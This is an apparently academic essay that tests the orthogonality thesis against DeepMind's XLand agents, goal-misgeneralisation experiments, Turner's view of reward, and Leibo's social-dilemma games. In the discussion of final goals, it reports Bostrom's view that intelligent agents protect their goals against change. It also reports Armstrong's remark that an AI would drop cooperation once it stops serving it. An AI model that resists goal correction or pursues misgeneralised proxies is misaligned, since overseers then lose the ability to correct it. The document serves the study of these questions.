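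In a note to the online version of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says he wants to shift the burden of proof, so that people who expect a sufficiently smart AI to work out the right morality have to argue for this instead of assuming it. XLand offers some support for his position, since its agent became more skilled without becoming generally gentle towards rivals. But the agent is an imperfect example of his thesis for several reasons.

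### The separation was partly built in

The goal turned out to be replaceable, which is unsurprising because DeepMind gave it to the network as a separate input, kept it out of the recurrent core and trained the network on hundreds of thousands of games with different goals.

Self reward-play, used in the first two generations, directly rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then for undoing it. Stooke and colleagues compare this to a match in which one player tries to satisfy a goal and the other tries to negate it, except that the same agent plays both sides in turn.

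The best reply is that Armstrong's claim concerns which agents can exist, so a designed example counts as much as an accidental one. His argument itself depends on designers who combine a goal with a skill. The goal-attention module wasn't essential either, since a simpler network still learned without it. But that network also received its goal as an input and trained on varied goals, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the separation would appear without either the goal input or the varied training.

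There is reason to think that capability and disposition are often not independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects a sharp division between intelligence and values, and describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden". On this view, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its knowledge and values develop together. The XLand agent fits this description in one respect, because it became good at what its goals rewarded, such as moving objects and keeping rivals away, but stayed poor at leading another player to a chosen place.

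An animal's basic needs stay much the same throughout its life, so it has little reason to learn skills in a form that would also serve very different needs. The XLand agent, by contrast, received a new goal in almost every game, so knowledge useful for only one goal would have been of little use in the next game. This suggests that training on varied goals makes skills reusable for opposite ones. If so, XLand shows that an agent can have such skills, but not that an agent trained towards one fixed goal is likely to have them.

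### The goal comes from outside

Bostrom's thesis concerns final goals, whereas the XLand agent receives a description of a goal from its environment. A taxi driver who takes one passenger to the airport and the next to the station hasn't changed final goals between trips. The agent may likewise have had one final goal throughout, which was to satisfy whatever description it received.

The first two generations of training strengthen this objection. In those generations, the agent earned reward alternately for satisfying the goal and for undoing it, while the description it received stayed the same. If the description was "pyramid near sphere", the agent earned reward for bringing the two together and then for separating them. From the third generation on, the same description came with reward only for having them together. So the description doesn't motivate the agent by itself, and training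 determines what the network does with it. It may be better to think of the description as information about how to earn reward than as something the agent wants.

Armstrong's gun example suggests a reply. He argues that a goal which one agent pursues only under pressure could become the final goal of a larger system that includes the source of the pressure. Something simpler works in XLand. Write π(a | h, g) for the probability that the network takes action a after observations h when its goal is g. Let g₁ be that the pyramid is near the sphere, and g₂ that it is not. Engineers could then make two players by wiring in one goal permanently:

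π₁(a | h) = π(a | h, g₁)

π₂(a | h) = π(a | h, g₂)

Neither player has a goal input any more, and both have the same learned weights. With a co-player who wants the pyramid near the sphere, the first would tend to help and the second to obstruct. By Armstrong's working definition, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Insofar as the original network is competent at both goals, each player meets this definition, and they have opposite goals. So whatever goal the original network has of its own, if any, we can make two equally skilled agents from it that treat the same co-player differently.

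How far this answers the objection depends on what counts as a final goal. Armstrong calls his definition informal, and even a thermostat might satisfy it, since it brings rooms that start at different temperatures to the same temperature. The XLand goal enters into every choice of action, so it may meet, at least minimally, Bostrom's condition that motives be integrated with decision-making.

Bostrom also expects intelligent agents to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. When Stooke and colleagues changed the XLand agent's goal during play, the agent made no visible attempt to keep the old one. But it had no way to prevent the change and had never experienced one in training, so we can infer little from its compliance about whether the goal was its own.

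The two wired-in players are therefore good evidence that the same skills can serve opposite goals. They are weaker evidence that the original network had opposite goals, and no evidence that either player has an attitude towards others. If the co-player's goal changed to keeping the objects apart, the first player would become its rival and the second its partner, though neither would have changed.

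### The goals are about objects and positions

XLand's goals describe physical facts, not how well another player is doing. The researchers therefore varied what the agent pursued without giving it a goal of caring about others or wishing them harm. Someone who believes capable agents tend to become considerate could accept every result from XLand and still say the researchers never tested the relevant kind of goal.

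Some of this gap closes on closer inspection of the rewards. Let r_A(s) and r_B(s) be the rewards of the agent and its co-player when the world is in state s. An agent whose only goal was the co-player's success would have

r_A(s) = r_B(s)

and one whose only goal was the co-player's failure would have

r_A(s) = 1 − r_B(s)

XLand can produce both patterns without referring to the co-player's reward. If the co-player's goal is g, giving the agent g as well produces the first pattern, and giving it the negation of g produces the second. Stooke and colleagues note that XLand's goals can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not", so the negation of a goal is always another possible goal. (The negation may be too long for the generated games, which had at most three options per goal. Negating "A and B, or C and D" takes four.) So in any single game, XLand can reward exactly the states that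 a purely kind or purely hostile player would want.

A kind agent would have to infer its co-player's goal and adjust when that goal changed, whereas the XLand agent is given g. The XLand agent was also weak at the skills this inference would require, judging by its failure to lead a follower. Understanding what others want probably wouldn't make an agent kind by itself, because Armstrong's anti-agent would need the same understanding to frustrate someone's plans. XLand provides no evidence on this point.

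The narrowness of the goals is less of a problem for another part of Armstrong's view, that cooperation is a useful tool for many final goals. He remarks in a note that an AI skilled in cooperation would drop it once it no longer served its purpose. An agent that helps to move a pyramid only because the pyramid's position earns it reward is using cooperation as a tool. XLand therefore gives some support to the more modest claim that skill at working with others doesn't guarantee goodwill towards them, even though the agent never had a goal about anyone's welfare.

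The agents' goals were narrow, so the results also leave open whether some dispositions require a minimum of capability. Bostrom allows that complicated motives might. Concern for what others want is more complicated than a preference about where a sphere is, and the XLand agent may not have been capable enough to have a real wish to help or to harm. If so, capability and disposition would not be fully independent at low levels of capability, even if they were at higher levels.

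### The agents cannot reflect on their goals

Philosophers in a long tradition have held that a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral reasons and act on them. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents are committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. These philosophers have in mind beings that can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, which a network trained to play games with pyramids cannot do.

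Müller and Cannon (2021) state a version of this objection for AI in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examine a common argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true, but of a different kind of intelligence. Escaping human control would take general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

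Müller and Cannon doubt the thesis if it is about general intelligence, because a general intelligence "would be able to reflect on goals". A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. A defender of the thesis would have to explain why a superintelligent agent could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them as a result, or would revise them but fail to act accordingly. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals.

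Müller and Cannon give the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as examples of instrumental intelligence. XLand's agent plays a much wider range of games, but it is also an example of instrumental intelligence. The environment sets its goal for the whole of a normal round, and nothing the agent does can change it. The agent also never has to decide which of two conflicting goals matters more, a situation that Müller and Cannon say often leads people to reflect. Even when an XLand goal has several options, satisfying any one of them earns the full reward. Müller and Cannon already accept that machines can have instrumental intelligence, so the agent gives them no reason to change their minds about general intelligence.

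Defenders of the thesis can reply that reflection needs some standard for judging a goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) sets out the usual reasoning with an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. If the AI judges the switch by its present goal, it will reject it, because switching would lead to fewer paperclips. Such an agent can reflect at length and still keep its goal.

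Müller and Cannon could answer that people don't reason like this, since they sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it. But people have many goals and can use some to criticise others. It is unclear whether an agent with a single overriding goal would have anything to criticise it with. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument for existential risk survives Müller and Cannon's criticism.

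Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. This is a strong objection to the view that skill alone produces morality, but a weaker one to Müller and Cannon, who can reply that a chess program never starts to reflect, however well it plays. They can say the same about the agents trained in XLand. Settling the dispute by experiment would require an agent that can examine and change its goals.

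### Possible, common and lasting

The claim that capability and disposition are independent can mean at least three things, and XLand supports them to very different degrees.

The claim that capability and disposition are independent can mean that high capability *can* occur with either a helpful or an unhelpful disposition. The XLand results support a limited form of this claim. One network was competent both at goals that led it to work with others and at goals that led it to work against them, and an engineer could make it either kind of player by fixing its goal input. This refutes the view that general skill at games must come with a particular way of treating co-players. The result applies only to simple goals about the physical world and to an agent far from superintelligent, and it concerns motives only if wired-in goals of this kind count as motives.

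XLand can't support the much stronger claim that such combinations are *common*, so that capable agents produced by ordinary training are as likely to have one disposition as another. Its designers chose the mixture of goals. They could have trained an agent only on shared goals, as DeepMind later did in the two-player version of AdA, and nobody would then have seen it oppose anyone. Armstrong doesn't make the stronger claim. He expects the first human-level AIs to come from particular teams whose methods aim at a narrow range of goals. He advises designers to work on the goals directly, because intelligence alone won't guarantee good ones.

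Efficiency is another reason to doubt that exchangeable goals will be common. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of an argument by a writer named Beren, presents full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency. A system that keeps meeting the same patterns can learn shortcuts for them, while one that must be ready for any goal has to do without many of these shortcuts. The finetuning experiment gives a rough idea of how much this reduces performance in XLand, since specialising in each game nearly doubled the general agent's average score. Developers who care about only a few tasks therefore have a reason to specialise their agents. The published results cover only the game on which each network specialised, so we don't know how well the specialised networks could still pursue other goals, including opposite ones.

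Finally, the claim can mean that the combination *persists* as intelligence grows. The nearest evidence is the series of 13 checkpoints, in which later copies of the agent were better at both hiding and seeking, which are opposed roles. But even the agent at the last checkpoint couldn't lead a willing follower to a coloured floor, so the series provides no evidence about agents that understand other people well or can question their own aims.

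*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in some environment, from a strong form, that they are compatible in every environment. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong form, in which an AI's circumstances lead it to change its own goal. In XLand, the environment supplies the goal at every moment, so the agent could not have abandoned it. A far more intelligent agent would also keep its goal description there, but only because it had no way to change it.

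## The view that the agent has a single disposition, to satisfy the goal it is given

A professional footballer may spend one season trying to stop a rival club's strikers from scoring, then sign for that club and spend the next season passing to them. Few people would conclude that his character had changed, because in both seasons he played for the club that paid him. Studying his transfer would teach us how contracts affect footballers, but very little about whether skilled footballers are kind.

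A critic of the independence argument can describe the XLand agent in the same way, with the goal description in place of the contract. The agent helps one co-player and opposes another, but its disposition is always to satisfy whatever goal it receives. On this view, Stooke and colleagues varied the agent's incentives but not its character, so their results can't show that character varies independently of skill.

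### One disposition with many manifestations

In the simplest philosophical analysis, saying that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C means that it would do M if C arose. Some dispositions link many circumstances to many results. Philosophers call these multi-track dispositions and often cite Gilbert Ryle's 1949 discussion of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives electric charge as an example. An electron is disposed to experience different forces at different distances from another charge, and it accelerates towards positive charges and away from negative ones. Physicists explain all of this by one property that never changes, the electron's charge.

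*Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* describes a bank balance as a disposition of the bank to honour your payments up to a certain amount, charge you at a certain rate, hand out cash on request, and so on through "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens". How the bank keeps track of all this is a separate question, for technicians. Ryle thought of minds in a similar way. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) explains that he believed minds exist but rejected the "two-worlds story", in which mental events happen alongside or behind bodily ones. A follower of Ryle could therefore say what the XLand agent is disposed to do without claiming anything about its inner life.

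It is less clear how to count dispositions. The philosopher E. J. Lowe denied that any disposition is multi-track, and on his view the agent would have a separate disposition for each goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that one word can refer to several dispositions. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, but a vet may mean poisonous to dogs, and these are different properties. "Helpful" is ambiguous in the same way in XLand, because an agent that helps a player who wants the pyramid near the sphere does not help one who wants them apart.

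A more useful test is whether one short rule predicts what the agent will do in new games. Ryan Wasserman and David Manley have proposed that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the detailed cases that fall under C. By this definition, whether the agent is disposed to help co-players depends on how many of the games reward helping, which the researchers decided. The same weights would look helpful or hostile depending on the selection of games. But the proportion of games in which the agent works towards its own goal would hardly change, which is a good reason to think its disposition concerns the goal and not the co-player.

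The footballer also has traits that no contract determines, such as his willingness to help an injured opponent to his feet. If the XLand agent has any comparable traits, they would show in the choices that its goal leaves open.

### Is indifference a form of separation?

Those who think capability and social disposition are independent can accept this description and use it to support their view. If the agent's only disposition is to satisfy its goal, then other players matter to it only as help or hindrance. Over five generations it became far more skilled, and nothing suggests that it began to care how the other players fared. Its capability therefore grew without any concern for others.

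This is a counterexample to the view that every kind of skill brings concern with it, but it doesn't show that skill and concern are independent. XLand at best provides examples of low and high skill without concern, and none of either with concern. The result would be the same if reinforcement learning could never produce concern at any level of skill, or if concern appeared only at a level far above that of XLand's agent.

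The training also discouraged concern for others, because the agent earned reward only for its own goal and reinforcement learning would have weakened any tendency to help others that delayed that goal. The absence of concern may therefore be evidence about the reward rather than about what skill brings with it. Concern could have survived where it did not interfere with the goal, but nobody has measured it separately from the agent's reward. The reply therefore shows, at most, that training that never rewards concern can produce a good deal of skill without it.

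### An agent can be skilled at the wrong goal

Both sides have so far assumed that the agent pursues the goal it is given. Its scores and how easily it took up a new goal during play support this. But an agent can score well in training by pursuing something else that usually coincides with the goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in several video games. It defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or offers more frequent success.

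In one of their games, the agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, so its total reward is at most

min(keys collected, chests reached)

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so each key let the agent open another chest. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the round trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying.

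The agent could still find its way around a maze and pick things up. But it had apparently learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were useful only for opening chests. It collected keys and visited chests now and then, probably because in training this had worked almost as well as trying to open chests.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from incompetence by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following fixed reactions without one. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path that led reliably to where the target used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. They add that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into this framework, which makes it hard to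 apply to XLand.

XLand has a clear case of an agent failing at the goal it was given rather than pursuing a different one. In some hand-written tests, the agent had to reach an object across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. Stooke and colleagues explain that the training worlds had no inescapable places, so the agent behaved as if it could never get trapped. This behavior was safe in training but not in these tests.

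### A social habit that outlived its reward

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly. One of its experiments is more relevant to social disposition because it involves a second player.

The agent had to visit several large coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from round to round. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes how the agent trained alongside an expert program that always took the correct order and dropped out at a random point in the round. The agent learned to follow the expert and did about as well as the expert.

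The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed the anti-expert too and was penalized repeatedly. DeepMind (2022) points out that the agent kept following even though it could observe the negative reward.

An observer who had seen only the training rounds might have said the agent was pursuing its goal with the help of a knowledgeable partner. In the test, the agent kept following the partner after the incentive reversed, which revealed a habit directed at the partner itself. Following someone neither helps nor harms them, so the experiment isn't an example of goodwill. But it shows that an agent can get good scores while having a constant way of relating to another player that the scores don't reveal, and the same could be true of XLand's agent. That agent doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it would have to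 notice from the picture alone that a habit had stopped working.

### How rare exceptions let a proxy survive

Varied training helps only if it varies the right things. In CoinRun, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent runs through an obstacle course to reach a coin, which was always at the far right in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end, even though the courses themselves had varied a great deal in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training courses made this failure much less common.

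Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why the rare cases matter so much. Let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other situations and at most 1 in each of these, so

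average loss in training ≤ α

Training never finds the exact best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

One remedy for misgeneralisation is to choose training situations by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in that situation. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies, its regret is greatest where the cheese lies elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes. An agent within ε of the best result on this measure is provably also within ε of the best average score in any later mix of the same situations. In experiments, agents trained on a fixed mix of mazes misgeneralised. Regret-based training did better, though some of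 those agents still misgeneralised. The approach assumes that the designers can train in the rare situations and that the reward is correct there.

XLand's goal descriptions rule out the crudest proxies. An agent that always went to one corner would fail most of its 700,000 games, because nearly every game had a different goal. Training could preserve only proxies that work for many goals, and a habit of treating all co-players alike is plausibly one of them.

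XLand's task filter compares the agent's scores with those of random play and with thresholds that change during training. It doesn't measure regret, which would compare them with the best possible play. The filter drops a cooperative game as too easy if the agent scores well despite a habit that slightly lowers its score, and as too hard if the habit stops it from scoring at all. The filter could therefore remove some of the games most likely to correct the habit, though nobody has tested whether it did.

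### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner raises a more general doubt about whether agents trained by reinforcement learning want reward, as people often assume. Turner argues that reward is better understood as what changes the network, because the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to reward. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are about recognising rubbish and picking it up. If none of them was about reward, training won't strengthen any thought about reward.

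Turner argues that training selects for whatever accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward. This is his reply to the objection that training keeps the agents that get the most reward, and so should produce agents that want it. If the target is always the only red object, for example, selecting agents that get reward also selects agents that reach red objects. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

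In XLand this choice can't arise, because the reward is 1 exactly when the goal is satisfied. But the argument also applies to the single-disposition view. "Satisfy whatever goal you receive" describes what the training selected for, but the network may instead contain a large collection of routines, such as going to any object the description mentions and picking it up. These routines could satisfy most goals without any general aim of satisfying them, and the agent would fail where they don't fit.

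Turner concedes that when an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, a routine for one task gets stronger only in that task, while anything useful across all of them gets stronger everywhere. This supports the single-disposition view, because few agents have trained on a broader range than XLand's, and checking whether the goal is satisfied and acting until it is would have been useful in every game. Stooke and colleagues also found that the network internally represents whether its goal is currently satisfied.

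However, an agent's internal signal of success doesn't show what its actions aim at. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the part of the network that chose actions with the part that predicted reward. The predictions were highest when the agent stood at the wall where the coin had usually been. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies for the coin.

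Turner limits his argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead in a model of the world, and even there it is contested. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If Gwern is right, agents may be more unified than Turner suggests. But even an agent that aimed at reward could keep a poor habit if it couldn't tell that the habit was reducing its reward.

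### The tagging habit

Stooke and colleagues report that the agent habitually tags any player who holds an object relevant to the agent's own goal. It also seeks out other players to see what they are doing, whatever those players' goals are. Apparently neither habit depends on what the other player wants, although the first might look hostile and the second sociable.

One explanation is that tagging is a sensible choice for an agent that can't see its co-player's goal. Let p be the probability that the player holding the object is a rival, b the reward gained by tagging a rival, and c the reward lost by tagging a partner. Tagging pays on average if

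p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

A tagged player loses about 22 timesteps plus the time it takes to walk back. Suppose that the agent loses 50 timesteps of reward in all by tagging a partner and saves 200 by tagging a rival. Tagging everyone then raises its expected reward whenever more than one holder in five is a rival. On this explanation, the habit fits the single-disposition view well, because the agent knows little about the other player and pursues its goal by choosing the action that gives more reward on average.

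A better agent would watch what each holder does and spare those carrying the object to the right place. But training may have put little pressure on the agent to learn this. If four holders in five are rivals, sparing the partners would gain an average of 10 timesteps per encounter, about 1% of the 900 in a round. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' reasoning, imperfect training can leave a loss this small in place. Selection wouldn't have helped much either, because the researchers judged each agent by its results with the least favourable mix of co-players.

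The other explanation is that tagging became a habit in its own right, like collecting keys. Tagging often came before reward in competitive games, so on Turner's account training would have strengthened whatever triggered it. If the trigger was simply "another player has my object", the agent would tag partners even after seeing clear signs of what those partners were doing. Each new generation also began by imitating the previous one up to the moment of reward. Tagging usually happens before that moment, so imitation could have passed the habit on.

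*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, discusses a related confusion, in which people design a reward that mixes what they ultimately want with what they believe will lead to it. XLand's designers avoided this mistake, since the reward does not include tagging. If tagging became an end for the agents, it did so through the learning process.

The two explanations predict different behavior when the agent's own goal is for the co-player to hold the yellow sphere. The agent then earns reward for as long as the co-player holds the sphere, whatever the co-player intends. An agent that pursues its goal would leave the co-player alone, while one driven by the habit would tag it and lose reward. XLand can express such goals, but the agent never scored in the test tasks that required them, so those tasks don't show how it would treat a co-player who already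 had the sphere.

On the published evidence, the habit isn't goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and colleagues define it, because their definition requires low reward and the agent scored in every cooperative game the researchers wrote by hand. The habit may have lowered its scores in those games without replacing its goal. "It satisfies the goal it is given" is therefore still a good summary of how the agent deals with objects, though it is less certain that it describes how the agent deals with other players.

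If the second explanation is right, the agent also tends to keep obstructing others when doing so no longer helps it. That tendency would count as a social disposition, even if nothing like hostility causes it. Researchers could compare it with capability by counting how often each checkpoint tags its partners. Stooke and colleagues do not report such counts, so it is unknown whether the tendency grew or faded as the agent became more skilled.

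## The view that cooperation grows with capability

In their conclusion, Stooke and colleagues list "the tendency to cooperate more with other competent agents" among the agent's general habits. This suggests a third reading of XLand, in which skill itself makes agents more cooperative. On the first two readings, how an agent treats others depends on its goals, so we can infer little about it from the agent's skill. If the third reading is right, a much more capable successor should be a better partner, even if nobody trained it to be one.

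### The case for the view

Some forms of cooperation are possible only for capable agents. Two players who want to gather five objects in one place have to find them, carry them and avoid undoing each other's work, and an agent that gets lost on the way can't do its share.

Capable agents also have more to lose by fighting each other. Suppose two players want the same sphere. The winner will score for 700 timesteps, and a player that leaves the sphere alone and uses another one will score for 500. If a player wins the fight with probability p and loses c timesteps of scoring while it fights, then fighting pays only when

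p × 700 − c > 500

Against an equally skilled rival, p is 1/2. If the fight uses up 150 timesteps, the player can expect 350 − 150 = 200 from fighting, so it does far better with the other sphere. As two players improve together, neither becomes more likely to win, but each gets better at taking the sphere back, so the fight can last longer.

The way the trend arose in XLand also supports the view. Later checkpoints avoided conflict and collaborated more when they played with copies of themselves, even though the training games had become more competitive over time, which might be expected to make an agent less cooperative. The agent had no human examples to copy and was not rewarded for a co-player's success. It also didn't train on the conflict-avoidance game or Chicken, or against the checkpoints it later met in them.

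### What follows from maximising reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, give a theoretical reason to expect something like this. They hypothesise that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. One of these is social intelligence, which they define as the ability to understand other agents and interact with them effectively. They argue that an agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually collect more reward, so a good reward maximiser in an environment with other agents will become socially skilled without special training.

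XLand fits this part of the hypothesis fairly well. But Silver and colleagues' account of social intelligence also includes much that is not cooperative. One of their examples is a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger and bluffs about where it has hidden its nuts. Another is a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness and so encourages young children to make less mess. They also see an advantage in reward maximisation because it lets an agent benefit from other agents' mistakes, whereas a player following an equilibrium strategy assumes its opponents make none. By this reasoning, a more capable agent should cooperate when that earns it reward, and deceive or exploit others when that earns it more.

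Silver and colleagues also remark that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal", meaning that many different goals would produce similar abilities. A squirrel that minimised pain, for example, would need to perceive, remember and plan much as one that minimised hunger does. Bostrom used the same word for a different claim, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. If Silver and colleagues are right, an agent's social skill is poor evidence of what it wants, because agents with quite different goals would all have acquired it.

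They present all this as a conjecture and don't guarantee how fast or how far such abilities will develop. The trained agents they cite play Go, chess and Atari games or control robot grippers, so this evidence doesn't show whether reward maximisers learn to work with a partner. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes another part of the hypothesis, that the reward can be a single number. XLand's reward is a single number that leaves out how the co-player is doing. Designers could add a second number for the co-player's success, but any resulting concern for others would come from the reward and not from capability alone.

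### The partner's capability

The phrase "with other competent agents" limits what Stooke and colleagues claim. Write C(i, j) for how often checkpoint i collaborates when it plays Chicken with checkpoint j. Playing each checkpoint with a copy of itself measures

C(1, 1), C(2, 2), … , C(13, 13)

The agent and its partner both become more capable from each match to the next, so a rise along this series could be due to either. We could credit the agent's own capability only if C(i, j) rose with i while j stayed the same. The researchers' account of matches with a very early checkpoint gives no sign of this, since the agent tended to dominate in them.

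The earlier calculation explains this without any change in the agent's motives. Against a clumsy rival, a skilled player might win nine times in ten and lose only 50 timesteps to the fight. Its expected reward from fighting is then 0.9 × 700 − 50 = 580, more than the 500 it would get by leaving the sphere alone. A purely selfish player would therefore fight the clumsy rival and give way to an equal. In XLand's conflict-avoidance game, the free sphere earns as much as the contested one, so even a player with no concern for its rival would avoid the fight, however clumsy the rival, because the free sphere is easier to get.

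The 13 checkpoints also all come from one training run, so they are not independent cases. If the network happened to become more peaceful between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, that change could persist in all the later ones and look like a steady effect of capability. Capability was also not the only thing that changed with training time. Later checkpoints had spent longer with strong co-players, and may have learned from that experience in particular that they lose a lot by fighting.

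### Gathering and Wolfpack

A better test would deliberately vary the agents' capability in more than one game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues came close to this at DeepMind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), four years before XLand. Stooke and colleagues say their own multi-agent analysis draws on this work.

Leibo and colleagues start from the standard definition of a social dilemma between two players. Let R be what each player gets if both cooperate and P what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if

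- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other;
- T > R or P > S, so a player has a reason to defect, out of greed in the first case and fear in the second.

XLand's version of Chicken fails the second and third conditions even with its intended payoffs, so it is not a social dilemma by this definition.

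In the usual textbook games, cooperating is a single move that anyone can make. Leibo and colleagues point out that in real life it is a course of action that takes time and skill, and so is defecting. They therefore built two games in which agents had to learn how to do either. Each agent saw part of a flat grid and could move, turn, stand still or, in Gathering, fire a beam. A small neural network, called a deep Q-network, estimated the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each step that led to reward r and a new situation s′, training moved the estimate a little, by a factor α, towards what had happened:

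Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is again the weight of later reward. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of the environment.

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. A player hit twice by the other's beam disappears from the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often a player fired its beam while both players were present. After 40 million steps, agents trained where apples were scarce, or where a hit removed a rival for a long time, were highly aggressive. Agents trained among plentiful apples were less aggressive.

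In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose when they increased the bonus for a joint capture or the distance within which a wolf counted as present. The wolves cooperated in two ways. Some met first and hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

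To check that these were real dilemmas, the researchers trained some agents in conditions that favoured cooperation and others in conditions that favoured defection, then paired them in every combination. The average scores gave them the payoffs R, P, S and T. In Gathering, most of the dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. A player that tagged a peaceful rival got all the apples. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each still had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with Chicken and the stag hunt, a game in which players defect only out of fear that their partner will.

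A third experiment varied how much weight the agents gave to later reward, whether they learned from a store of 100,000 or 1,000,000 recent experiences, and whether their network was smaller or larger.

| Change to the agent | Effect on defection in Gathering | Effect on defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later reward | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
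| Larger network | More | Less |

All three changes could be seen as increases in capability, since each gives the agent more foresight, more experience or more capacity to learn. Yet foresight made the agents less cooperative in both games, while experience made them more cooperative. In Gathering, the benefit of tagging a rival comes later, when the apples are uncontested, so only an agent that values later reward will do it. Experience with the other player helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it.

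Leibo and colleagues suggest that network size might be interpreted as cognitive capacity. The larger network learned to fight more in the apple-collecting game but to cooperate more in Wolfpack. They explain that in each game it learned more of the behaviour that was harder to learn. A player can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to track a moving target to hit it with the beam. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can chase the prey without regard to its partner, while hunting together requires coordination.

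One can put their explanation as a simple rule. Let V(π) be the reward that policy π earns and D(π) how difficult it is to learn. An agent with capacity K then ends up with

the policy π with the highest V(π) among those with D(π) ≤ K

Raising K changes how cooperative an agent is only if it lets the agent learn a more rewarding policy. The agent becomes more cooperative if that policy involves helping others, and less cooperative if it involves harming them. If neither helping nor harming earns more reward, its level of cooperation stays the same. When Leibo and colleagues made apples very plentiful, even agents with the most foresight did not learn to attack, because having the apples to themselves would not have let them eat any faster.

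By this rule, XLand's trend towards avoiding conflict may reflect the test game more than capable agents in general. Carrying the free sphere is no harder than carrying the contested one, but recognising which sphere will cause conflict takes some skill, so the peaceful choice demanded more. A game in which fighting demanded more skill and earned more reward might have produced the opposite trend. Gathering seems to have been such a game. Most differences in aggression there appeared early in training and persisted, but when further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

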